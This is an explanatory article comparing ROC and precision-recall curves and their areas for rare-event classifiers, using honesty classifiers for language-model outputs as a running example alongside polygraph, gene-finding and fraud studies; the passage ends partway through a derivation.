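# ROC curves versus precision-recall curves for rare-event classifiers

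## What the two curves measure

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. Most classifiers give each case a score, then use a cut-off to turn the score into a yes or a no. The receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC curve) and the precision-recall curve are the two usual plots of how well the scores separate the classes across all possible cut-offs. Both come from the same scores, but when one class is very rare they can give very different impressions of the same classifier.

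An honesty classifier is any detector that scores the outputs of a language model (an AI system that writes text) for dishonesty. Some are probes, small classifiers trained on the language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Others are language models that read and grade the finished text. If the monitored model is mostly honest, an honesty classifier is a rare-event classifier, because it has to find a few dishonest outputs among many honest ones.

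### Four outcomes and four rates

The classifier flags every output that scores above the cut-off, called the threshold. By convention, the class a classifier looks for is the "positive" class, so a dishonest output is a positive. At any given threshold, every output falls into one of four cells.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest output | True positive (TP): a catch | False negative (FN): a miss |
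| Honest output | False positive (FP): a false alarm | True negative (TN): rightly left alone |

Four rates follow from the counts in these cells:

- Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is TP / (TP + FN), the share of dishonest outputs that the classifier flags.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is FP / (FP + TN), the share of honest outputs that the classifier flags.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged outputs that are dishonest.
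- Prevalence, or the base rate, is (TP + FN) divided by the total, the share of all outputs that are dishonest. Its symbol is π.

Recall uses only the table's row of dishonest outputs, and the FPR uses only the row of honest ones, so neither changes if the test set happens to hold more of one kind. Precision uses a column, which includes outputs from both rows, so it depends on how many of each kind the test set contains. An FPR of 5% means that 5% of the honest outputs set off an alarm. The share of alarms that are false is 1 minus the precision, which can be very different from the FPR.

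Raising the threshold lowers the FPR and usually lowers recall too; lowering it does the reverse. The pair of TPR and FPR at one threshold is an operating point. Sameni (2026) points out in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* that the threshold is the only thing left to choose for a trained classifier on a fixed test set. That choice determines every entry in the table.

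### Drawing both curves from ten scores

The table below lists ten made-up example outputs, four dishonest and six honest, from the highest score to the lowest. The threshold drops past one output at a time, and each row gives the running counts once the classifier has flagged that output and everything above it.

| Rank | Score | Truth | TP | FP | Recall (TPR) | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
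| 1 | 0.97 | dishonest | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.91 | dishonest | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.84 | honest | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.78 | dishonest | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.66 | honest | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.59 | honest | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.47 | honest | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.40 | dishonest | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
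| 9 | 0.22 | honest | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.08 | honest | 4 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

At rank 4, for instance, the classifier has flagged four outputs, three of them dishonest. Recall is 3/4, the FPR is 1/6 and precision is 3/4.

The ROC curve has the FPR on its horizontal axis and the TPR on its vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing. As the threshold falls, each dishonest output flagged moves the curve up by a quarter and each honest one moves it right by a sixth, until it reaches the top right, where the classifier flags everything. A good classifier's curve rises early and passes close to the top left corner.

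The precision-recall curve plots the same ten rows with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical, so the best corner is now the top right. The curve is jagged because precision can fall and then rise again. In the table, it drops to 0.67 at the third output and recovers to 0.75 at the fourth. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, gives a search ranking where the three relevant documents sit at ranks 6, 9 and 10, and precision climbs from 17% to 22% to 30% as recall grows. Researchers who study search engines often smooth the curve by setting the precision at each recall level to the highest precision found at that level or beyond, which can raise a precision figure but never lower it.

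Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that for a fixed dataset the two curves contain the same confusion matrices, except at zero recall, where precision and recall do not determine the number of false positives. They also proved that one classifier's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve does too. If the two classifiers' curves cross, the classifier with the larger area under the ROC curve can have the smaller area under the precision-recall curve.

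Two points on an ROC curve can be joined with a straight line, because choosing randomly between their thresholds, with the right probabilities, achieves any point on that line. The same random choice does not produce a straight line on the precision-recall plot. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, where one threshold yields 5 true and 5 false positives and the next yields 10 and 30. Between them, each extra true positive brings five more false positives, so precision at the sixth true positive is 6/16, or 0.375. A straight line between the two points would give 0.45. The error can be much larger. In another of their examples, where the curve is built from one observed point, the straight line gives an area of 0.50 when the correct area is 0.031.

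### The area under each curve

People usually summarize a curve by the area under it. For the ROC curve, this area is called the AUROC, and in the ten-output example it is 0.79. Each honest output adds a strip one sixth wide and as tall as the recall reached by that point. The six heights are 0.50, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 1.00 and 1.00, which add up to 4.75, so the area is 4.75 / 6, or 0.79.

The height of each strip is also the share of dishonest outputs that score above that strip's honest output. The average height is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest output outscores a randomly chosen honest one. Counting the 4 × 6 = 24 possible pairs gives the same result. The top two dishonest outputs each outscore all six honest ones, the third outscores five, and the fourth outscores two, so the dishonest output scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, or 0.79. (A tie would count as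 half a pair.) Sameni derives the same equality for continuous score distributions. Statisticians knew this quantity as the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic long before machine learning researchers began using it.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is usually estimated by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at the rank of each dishonest output. In the example, that is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.81, which is close to the AUROC only by coincidence. The AUPRC puts much more weight on the top of the list, where a single honest output ranked first would lower the precision at every dishonest output below it. Unlike the AUROC, it can't be interpreted as the probability that a random dishonest output outranks a random honest one.

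A classifier that assigns random scores flags the same share of dishonest outputs as of honest ones at any threshold. Its TPR therefore always equals its FPR, and its ROC curve is the diagonal, with an area of 0.5. The outputs it flags contain the same proportion of dishonest ones as the whole test set, so its precision equals the prevalence π at every threshold, and its AUPRC is also π (on a small test set, the AUPRC scatters around a slightly higher value). Even a good classifier's precision-recall curve ends at π, because flagging every output gives full recall and a precision of π. This is why the precision in the last row of the table is 0.40.

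An AUROC of 0.5 means chance performance on any test set, but an AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing the prevalence. An AUPRC of 0.30 is worse than chance if half the outputs are dishonest, but 300 times the chance level if one in a thousand is.

The two measures respond differently to a change in prevalence. Replacing each honest output in the example with ten copies at the same score, while keeping the four dishonest outputs, lowers prevalence from 40% to about 6%. Rates computed within one row of the outcome table do not change, so the ROC curve is the same and the AUROC is still 0.79. But the third dishonest output now has ten false alarms above it instead of one, and the fourth has forty instead of four. Their precisions fall to 3/13 and 4/44, and average precision drops from 0.81 to 0.58. For the ROC curve to stay the same, the scores within each class must keep the same distribution.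 Copying the honest outputs guarantees this, but adding ten times as many new and stranger honest outputs might not.

### Where the curves came from

The ROC curve comes from radar engineering. A radar operator looking at a noisy screen has to decide whether a blip is a plane. An operator who answered "plane" every time would spot every plane, so the engineers tracked false alarms as well as hits. An article in Acoustics Today (2021) places the origin of this approach, signal detection theory, at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics there, and the psychologists Spike Tanner, John Swets and David Green applied it to psychophysics, the study of how people perceive faint sounds and other stimuli. Huijzer.xyz's *The history of the ROC curve* (2024) traced the name to technical reports from 1953 and found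 no evidence of wartime use, although many accounts date the curve to the Second World War. It is one blogger's literature search, but it quotes the reports directly.

Precision and recall come from librarianship, where arguments in the 1950s over the best way to index documents led some librarians to run tests. According to Sanderson, a group led by Allen Kent was the first to describe the two measures together, in 1955, under the names "pertinence factor" and "recall factor". The best-known tests were the Cranfield experiments, which the librarian Cyril Cleverdon ran between 1958 and 1966. Robertson (2008) recalls in *On the history of evaluation in IR* that the first round checked only whether a search found one known document, and that critics objected that this measured recall and ignored precision. The second round added judgements of which documents were relevant to each query, and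 Cleverdon used the results to plot precision against recall.

In 1963, Swets proposed that retrieval researchers switch to what was in effect an ROC curve, with recall plotted against "fallout", their word for the false-positive rate. According to the "Evaluation" chapter of van Rijsbergen's textbook *Information Retrieval* (1979), Swets wanted a single number for how well a system could discriminate, unaffected by how readily it returned documents. The proposal was attractive in theory, but the field did not adopt it.

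### From the two rates to precision

One formula connects the axes of the two plots. Take N outputs, of which πN are dishonest and (1 − π)N honest. The classifier flags a share TPR of the first group, which gives π·TPR·N true alarms, and a share FPR of the second, which gives (1 − π)·FPR·N false ones. Precision is the true alarms divided by all the alarms, and N cancels:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

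This formula is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. Van Rijsbergen's chapter has the same equation, with prevalence called "generality". When TPR equals FPR, the classifier is useless and its precision is π. The formula is easier to use in your head as odds. The odds that an alarm is true are the odds of dishonesty before the alarm, π / (1 − π), multiplied by TPR / FPR.

For example, an honesty classifier might screen 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are dishonest, so π is 0.1%. At the chosen threshold, its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 5%, which would look respectable in most test reports.

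| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

The classifier catches 90 of the 100 dishonest outputs but also flags 4,995 honest ones, so its precision is 90 / 5,085, or about 1.8%. Someone checking the alarms reads about 55 false ones for each true one. An alarm multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 18 (90% / 5%), but the odds started at 1 to 999, so they are still only 18 to 999.

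Accuracy, the share of all outputs classified correctly, is unhelpful here because this classifier scores 95%, while one that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. The AUROC also looks good. If this classifier gave only a yes-or-no verdict, its ROC curve would be two straight lines meeting at the operating point, with an area of 0.925 under them. The area under its precision-recall curve, with the coin-flip interpolation described above, would be about 0.016. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, attribute the gap to the denominator of the FPR, which is the number of actual negatives. When negatives are plentiful, even a large number of false alarms produces a low FPR. For at least half of its alarms to be true at the same recall, this classifier could raise at most 90 false alarms on the 99,900 honest outputs, an FPR of about 0.09%.

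## The case for precision-recall curves

The main complaint against the AUROC is that it can be high even when nearly all of a classifier's alarms are false, as in the screening example above. When honest outputs are plentiful, a large number of false alarms barely raises the FPR but directly lowers precision. Most arguments for precision-recall curves start from this difference.

### An AUROC of 0.98 with mostly false alarms

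Suppose an honesty classifier's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for honest outputs, and one with mean 2.904 and variance 1 for dishonest outputs. The difference between a random dishonest score and a random honest one is then normal with mean 2.904 and variance 2. The classifier's AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(2.904 / √2) ≈ 0.98, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

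At a threshold t, the FPR is 1 − Φ(t) and the recall is Φ(2.904 − t). The table shows results at four thresholds for 100,000 outputs. The prevalence is 1 in 1,000, so 100 outputs are dishonest and 99,900 are honest.

| Threshold | FPR | Recall | Dishonest outputs flagged | Honest outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5% | 90% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 2.326 | 1% | 72% | 72 | 999 | 7% |
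| 3.090 | 0.1% | 43% | 43 | 100 | 30% |
| 3.719 | 0.01% | 21% | 21 | 10 | 68% |

The first row matches the earlier screening example. Even at an FPR of 1%, the classifier produces about 14 false alarms for each true one. Raising the threshold until half of the alarms are true lowers the FPR to about 0.03%, but the classifier then catches only about 30 of the 100 dishonest outputs. The area under its precision-recall curve is about 0.34, which is 340 times the chance level but far below the perfect score of 1.

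On a test set with equal numbers of honest and dishonest outputs, the same classifier has a precision of 99% at an FPR of 1%. Its AUROC is 0.98 on both test sets, so a reader who knows only the AUROC can't tell which precision a reviewer will get.

The AUROC also gives very little weight to the thresholds a reviewer could tolerate. It averages recall over every FPR from 0 to 100%, and FPRs below 1% make up one hundredth of that range. If this classifier caught nothing at FPRs below 1%, its AUROC would fall by less than 0.01, yet every threshold that gives it a precision above 7% has an FPR below 1%.

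### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The same arithmetic applies to lie detectors for people. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers whether the government should use polygraph tests to screen staff at nuclear weapons laboratories and similar sites. It uses a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, which is again a prevalence of 1 in 1,000. The hypothetical test has an "accuracy index" of 0.90. This index is an AUROC, and the report also uses it to label the ROC curves in its review of polygraph experiments.

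| Aim of the threshold | Spies flagged (of 10) | Loyal employees flagged (of 9,990) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 5% |

The first threshold flags about 200 loyal employees for each spy it catches. The second has an FPR of only 0.4% and classifies over 99.5% of the employees correctly, but it misses eight of the ten spies.

The committee thought 0.90 was generous. It drew on 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most about mock crimes, and judged that their accuracy figures were almost certainly higher than what examiners achieve in the field. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in security screening.

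A screening test with low precision can still be useful. The National Research Council notes that doctors sometimes screen for uncommon conditions with imperfect tests because they can follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so the Council advised agencies that still used it to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. How much low precision matters for an honesty classifier likewise depends on how much work it takes to check an alarm and how reliable the check is.

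### When the two areas disagree

Switching plots cannot reverse the ranking of two classifiers when one is at least as good at every threshold level of recall. Davis and Goadrich proved that if one curve dominates another in ROC space, it also dominates in precision-recall space. At equal recall, two classifiers have caught the same number of dishonest outputs, so they can differ only in their false alarms. Extra false alarms raise the FPR and lower precision, whatever the prevalence. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) restates the theorem for forecasts and describes dominance as the only objective ranking of ROC curves. If two curves cross, any ranking of the classifiers depends on which thresholds matter more.

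The two areas can then give opposite answers. With 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, Davis and Goadrich compare one curve that has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514 with another that has an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. Two simple rankings come out very close to these figures:

- The first puts ten positives at the very top and scatters the other ten evenly among the first 1,500 negatives.
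- The second scatters all 20 positives evenly among the first 500 negatives.

A reviewer with time for ten cases would find ten positives with the first ranking and probably none with the second. But a reviewer who had to find all 20 positives would read about 1,520 cases with the first ranking and about 520 with the second. The first ranking has the higher AUPRC and is better when reviewers can read only a few cases, while the second has the higher AUROC and is better for an exhaustive search. Someone monitoring a language model's outputs for dishonesty can usually read only a small fraction of them, so they have good reason to care about the top of the list.

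ROC and precision-recall curves also disagree on real data. Davis and Goadrich plotted both curves for two algorithms on a cancer-detection dataset with few positives. The algorithms looked close to optimal and about equally good in the ROC plot, but in the precision-recall plot one was clearly ahead and both had a lot of room for improvement.

### Joining the points correctly

Precision-recall curves are easier to draw wrongly than ROC curves. A straight line between two points overstates precision, as the earlier examples showed, and the correct method is to interpolate the counts. Suppose one threshold gives TP₁ true and FP₁ false positives, and a lower one gives TP₂ and FP₂. Each extra true positive between them brings s = (FP₂ − FP₁) / (TP₂ − TP₁) false ones, so after x extra true positives:

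precision = (TP₁ + x) / (TP₁ + x + FP₁ + s·x)

The mistake is worst when the known points are far apart. In the example where a straight line gives an area of 0.50 instead of 0.031, the dataset has 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, and the only observed point has 2% recall and 100% precision. At 50% recall, the line from that point to the end of the curve gives a precision of about 51%, while the formula gives less than 1%.

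This could easily happen with an honesty classifier. A language model that grades outputs from 1 to 10 yields at most ten thresholds, and most outputs may share one or two grades. Average precision avoids the problem if it is computed as a sum over the observed thresholds, because it doesn't interpolate between points.

Davis and Goadrich also found how to build the best possible precision-recall curve from a set of points. They draw the ROC curve's convex hull, the tightest outward-bulging line around its points, and then convert the hull to precision and recall. They warn that the thresholds on the hull must come from separate tuning data, since picking them on the test set would overstate the classifier's performance.

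### Simulated classifiers and gene finders

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) make the most direct experimental case for the precision-recall curve in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated five classifiers, ranging from random to perfect, by drawing scores for positives and negatives from separate distributions. Both versions of the test had 1,000 positives, but one had 1,000 negatives and the other had 10,000. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

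The ROC curves were the same for the balanced and imbalanced data, but the precision-recall curves changed. At one operating point, a classifier had a recall of 50% and an FPR of 16%. In the balanced data, that meant 500 true alarms and 160 false ones, a precision of about 76%. In the imbalanced data, it meant 500 true alarms and 1,600 false ones, a precision of about 24%. This difference follows from the definitions, so the simulation illustrates the arithmetic more than it tests a hypothesis. The researchers' main claim is that readers will see the same ROC curve in both cases and draw the same conclusion about how reliable the alarms are.

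Two of their other simulated classifiers make a stronger argument, because both have an AUROC of 0.80 and they differ only in how they rank the top cases. In the one with "poor early retrieval", the negatives' scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 while the positives' scores bunch towards 1. In the one with "good early retrieval", the positives spread evenly and the negatives bunch towards 0. The distributions give these ROC curves:

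- Poor early retrieval: TPR = 1 − (1 − FPR)⁴
- Good early retrieval: TPR = FPR^(1/4)

The two classifiers have the same AUROC, but at an FPR of 1%, the poor one catches 4% of the positives and the good one catches 32%. Their precision also differs greatly at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, which is far lower than in the original simulation. The poor classifier's TPR is never more than four times its FPR, so its precision cannot exceed 0.4% at any threshold, while the good one reaches 50% precision at 10% recall. An honesty classifier that performed like the poor one would be nearly useless for finding rare dishonest outputs, but one that performed like the good one could be worth running.

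Saito and Rehmsmeier also searched the biomedical literature to see how researchers evaluated support vector machines, a common type of classifier, in genome-wide studies. Of 33 studies with large, imbalanced datasets, 22 used ROC curves or the AUROC, and only four used precision-recall curves or the area under them.

They then re-analyzed a published comparison of programs that look for microRNA genes, which encode short RNA molecules that regulate other genes. They ran five programs on two test sets. The first had 819 real microRNAs and 11,060 fakes made by shuffling the sequences of real ones, so 6.9% were positive. The second had 111 known microRNA genes among 13,444 other candidates from a worm's genome, so 0.8% were positive.

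| Program | AUROC, shuffled fakes | AUROC, worm genome | AUPRC, shuffled fakes | AUPRC, worm genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.707 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 0.106 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.035 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.015 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.054 |

On the shuffled fakes, RNAfold's AUROC is only 0.027 below miPred's, but its AUPRC is 0.306 lower. On the worm genome, RNAmicro has the highest AUROC by a wide margin, but MiRFinder's AUPRC is about twice RNAmicro's. MiRFinder reaches a precision of about 25% at a recall of 25%. The other programs' precision stays close to chance at every level of recall.

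Saito and Rehmsmeier are only partly right to present the worm results as a failure that the ROC plot hides. Four of the five AUROCs also fell sharply between the two test sets, which showed that the worm data were harder. Part of the drop in AUPRC comes from the lower prevalence, which would have reduced AUPRC even if the programs had ranked the genes equally well. The reversal between RNAmicro and MiRFinder is cleaner evidence, because both programs scored the same candidates at the same prevalence.

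### Fraud, yeast and ozone

*Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (Imani, Joudaki and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison that covers rarer positives. It uses three datasets: card transactions (0.17% fraudulent), yeast proteins (1.35% in the class of interest) and air measurements (about 3% above an ozone limit). For each dataset, the researchers trained 20 classifiers by fitting each of four types to the original training set and to four versions with synthetic positives added.

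They then ranked the 20 classifiers by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Between the AUROC and the AUPRC, τ was 0.34 on the fraud data, 0.11 on yeast and 0.05 on ozone. Between the AUPRC and the H-measure, a score that weights the two kinds of error by their assumed severity, τ was 0.70, 0.84 and 0.72 on the same datasets.
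Selecting by AUROC would therefore often have led to a different classifier than selecting by AUPRC.

The fraud result is the most reliable of the three. The yeast dataset has only 20 positives, and the 30% that Imani and colleagues held back for testing contained about six. With so few, moving one positive a few places can change how the classifiers rank, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. The ozone test data had about 17 positives. All three datasets are tables of measurements, and the researchers note that the metrics might behave differently on text or images.

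Their most striking example is weaker evidence for the precision-recall curve than it seems. On the fraud data, a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) raised 15 false alarms when trained on the original data and 2,019 when synthetic positives were added. Its AUROC rose from 0.953 to 0.968, while its AUPRC barely changed, from 0.708 to 0.705. Neither area reflects the extra false alarms because neither depends on a particular threshold. The added positives raised the scores while the threshold stayed fixed, so many more transactions crossed it. A stricter threshold would have removed most of the false alarms.

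Imani and colleagues conclude that the AUROC should not be the main measure for such rare events. They recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between the classifier's flags and the truth) and the F₂ score (which combines precision and recall, with more weight on recall), both taken at a fixed threshold. They put the AUPRC and the H-measure second. Their results support looking at false alarms directly more than they support using the area under any particular curve.

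### Objections to the curve

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the general claim that the AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare. Other critics have found problems in the geometry of the precision-recall plot.

#### The baseline moves

Precision depends on prevalence, both for a random classifier and for a good one. At an FPR of 1%, the honesty classifier with an AUROC of 0.98 has a precision of 99% if half the outputs are dishonest, 42% if one in a hundred is, and 7% if one in a thousand is. AUPRCs from test sets with different prevalences are therefore not comparable, even if the outputs are otherwise alike.

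Defenders of precision-recall curves usually reply that precision should change with prevalence because the reviewer's experience does too. Saito and Rehmsmeier consider the changing baseline an advantage, since its height gives a sense of how hard the task is. To compare datasets, researchers can recompute precision at one agreed prevalence. The text-mining paper *CoCoScore*, for example, adjusts every AUPRC to 10% positives. This defense works as long as the prevalence is realistic. If a research team makes half of its test outputs dishonest for convenience, the AUPRC won't reflect reviewers' actual workload.

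#### Part of the plot is out of reach

Any combination of TPR and FPR is possible in principle, but some combinations of precision and recall are not. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with 100 positives and 200 negatives. A classifier with a recall of 60% and a precision of 20% would need 60 true alarms and 240 false ones, but there are only 200 negatives. At recall r and prevalence π, precision can't be lower than πr / (1 − π + πr), which is what a classifier gets if it ranks every negative above every positive.

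The area under this lowest possible curve is a minimum score that even the worst classifier receives:

minimum AUPRC = 1 + (1 − π)·ln(1 − π) / π

The minimum AUPRC is 0.31 when half the cases are positive, 0.05 at 10%, 0.005 at 1% and 0.0005 at 0.1%. Discarding negatives until a test set is balanced can therefore raise the minimum by about 0.3 with no change to the classifier. To correct for this, Boyd and colleagues subtract the minimum from the AUPRC and divide by 1 minus the minimum, so that the worst ranking always scores 0 and the best scores 1. Their correction does not change the order of classifiers on a single test set.

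The objection matters little for rare events, and Boyd and colleagues themselves call the effect negligible when the imbalance is extreme. It matters more when results are averaged over several test sets. In a film database they examined, the lowest possible AUPRC was 0.31 for a prediction task where about half the cases were positive and about 0.03 for one where 5% were. Averaging results from a balanced honesty test and a realistic one would mix scales in the same way.

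#### Precision is hard to average

Flach and Kull (2015) argue in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* that the AUPRC uses the wrong kind of average, the arithmetic mean, to combine precision values. Suppose one batch of alarms has a precision of 50%, another has 10%, and each contains ten true alarms. The arithmetic mean of the two precisions is 30%. But the batches contain 20 and 100 alarms, so a reviewer reads 120 alarms to find 20 true ones, a precision of 17%. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals and inverts the result, gives the correct 17%. The widely used F₁ score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

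Flach and Kull propose to keep the idea of the plot but change its axes. As a baseline, they take a classifier that flags everything, which has a recall of 1 and a precision of π. They then rescale precision and recall by their reciprocals, so that a value of π becomes 0 and a value of 1 stays at 1:

precision gain = 1 − [π / (1 − π)] · FP / TP

recall gain = 1 − [π / (1 − π)] · FN / TP

A precision-recall-gain curve rescales precision and recall so that straight lines between points are valid interpolations and the baseline is the same diagonal at any prevalence. The area under the curve is directly related to the average F₁ score, rescaled in the same way, over a certain distribution of thresholds.

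To test whether this matters in practice, they ranked 30 models on each of 886 classification tasks from OpenML, a public repository of machine learning results. The top-ranked model differed between the old and new precision-recall areas in 24% of the tasks, and between the AUPRC and the AUROC in 29%. The overall rankings were still very similar, with correlations of 0.95 or 0.96 between each pair of measures. These tasks were not selected for rare positives, so the results are weak evidence of how often the measures would disagree when only 1 in 1,000 cases is positive.

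Flach and Kull are right about averaging, but their remedy works poorly for very rare events. For the honesty classifier in the running example, precisions of 7%, 30% and 68% become precision gains of 0.986, 0.998 and 0.9995. A reviewer would notice a huge difference between those three thresholds, but they nearly coincide on the new plot. The rescaling measures improvement over flagging everything, and when one output in a thousand is dishonest, almost any useful classifier improves on that enormously. Precision gains therefore cluster near 1, much as critics complain that AUROC values do.

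A simpler reply is to read individual points off the ordinary curve instead of averaging. Reporting that 30% of alarms are true at a recall of 43% requires no interpolation or choice of mean, and a reviewer can estimate the workload directly from it. This requires stating the prevalence and choosing a threshold that someone has a reason to use.

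## The case for ROC curves

Defenders of the ROC curve accept that when events are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than true detections. But they argue that a measure of the classifier should not depend on prevalence, which is a property of the outputs being screened. The AUROC is unaffected by prevalence, while the AUPRC combines prevalence and the classifier's skill in one number.

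### The same score at any prevalence

Sameni derives the AUROC from the score distributions of the two classes, and the result does not depend on prevalence. Two teams can therefore compare AUROCs for honesty classifiers even if half the outputs in one team's test set are dishonest and only 1% are in the other's, provided that the honest outputs are alike in both sets and so are the dishonest ones.

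Comparing the AUPRCs from two such tests could be misleading. The classifier in the running example has an AUPRC of about 0.34 when one output in a thousand is dishonest, while random scores get about 0.50 on a balanced test set. Someone who compared the two numbers without knowing the prevalences would choose the random scores.

In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) calculated AUROC and AUPRC across the whole range of true-positive and true-negative rates, first with classes of equal size and then with 5% positives. The AUROC did not change anywhere in that range, but the AUPRC fell by at least 0.2 over most of it and by up to 0.4 in places.

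Baker, Bosch and colleagues also make comparability central to their defense of the AUROC in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*. They were answering a 2023 article by Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues that criticized using the AUROC for high-stakes predictions, such as who will reoffend or drop out of school. Baker and colleagues reply that many of the complaints, such as that people choose a model by a single number or overlook bias between groups, apply to every metric. They also point to the AUROC's fixed chance level and to the standard statistical tests for comparing two AUROCs. They still advise against reporting the AUROC alone.

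### Simulations and antibodies

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tested the point by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They drew scores for negatives from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and scores for positives from the same distribution shifted up by 0.5, 1 or 1.5. This gave three classifiers with AUROCs of about 0.64, 0.76 and 0.86. Each dataset had 10,000 cases, with 1 positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and they repeated every combination 1,000 times.

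The median AUROC of each classifier was the same at all three ratios, while the AUPRC changed drastically. Saito and Rehmsmeier had found the same pattern and concluded that the ROC plot hides poor performance. Richardson and colleagues argue that it hides nothing, because anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate the precision from the TPR and FPR at any point on the curve. In one of their examples, a single point corresponds to a precision of 0.87 with 9 negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99.

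They also checked whether a simple correction could remove the effect of prevalence from the AUPRC. They tried subtracting the chance level, dividing by it, and rescaling the AUPRC between fixed limits, but none of these worked. The ten-output example from the first section shows why. Copying each honest output ten times changes every version of the AUPRC:

| Version of the AUPRC | 40% dishonest | 6% dishonest |
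|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Minus the chance level | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Divided by the chance level | 2.0 | 9.3 |
| Rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect is 1 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The corrected scores move in different directions. The effect of prevalence depends on where the false alarms fall in the ranking, so no single adjustment suits every classifier.

The AUROC's stability depends on which negatives are added or removed, as Richardson and colleagues show with real data. They used Paragraph, a program that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target, on a test set with about 27% positives. When they added or removed negatives at random, the AUROC stayed the same and the AUPRC changed. When they instead added many copies of the lowest-scoring negative, the AUROC rose and the AUPRC stayed the same.

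The ten-output example behaves the same way. There are two ways to go from 6 honest outputs to 60:

| Test set | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 4 dishonest, 6 honest | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Each honest output copied ten times | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 54 honest outputs added below all the others | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The last two test sets have the same prevalence, so prevalence can't explain the difference between their AUROCs. The added outputs in the last set are trivially easy, and each one adds four pairs that the classifier ranks correctly. Richardson and colleagues think this explains why some ecologists found the AUROC inflated for rare species. Those studies lowered the species' prevalence by testing over a larger area, which probably added many places where the species obviously could not live.

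Defenders of ROC curves say that the AUROC should rise in such cases because the task has become easier. That is fair, but it weakens the claim that AUROCs from different test sets are comparable, because two honesty test sets can have the same prevalence and still differ greatly in how many of their honest outputs look suspicious.

### Two averages of the false-positive rate

McDermott and colleagues make the most detailed theoretical case against preferring the AUPRC whenever positives are rare. Their first theorem writes both areas in terms of false-positive rates. Pick a dishonest output at random and set the threshold at its score, t. Let FPR(t) be the false-positive rate at that threshold and F(t) the "firing rate", which is the share of all outputs that the classifier flags there. If E stands for the average over all dishonest outputs, then:

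AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

The first line restates the pair-counting interpretation, since FPR(t) is the share of honest outputs that outrank the chosen dishonest one. The second follows from Bayes' rule. Flagged honest outputs make up (1 − π)·FPR(t) of all outputs, so dividing by F(t) gives the share of alarms that are false. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the precision, and the AUPRC averages this precision over the dishonest outputs.

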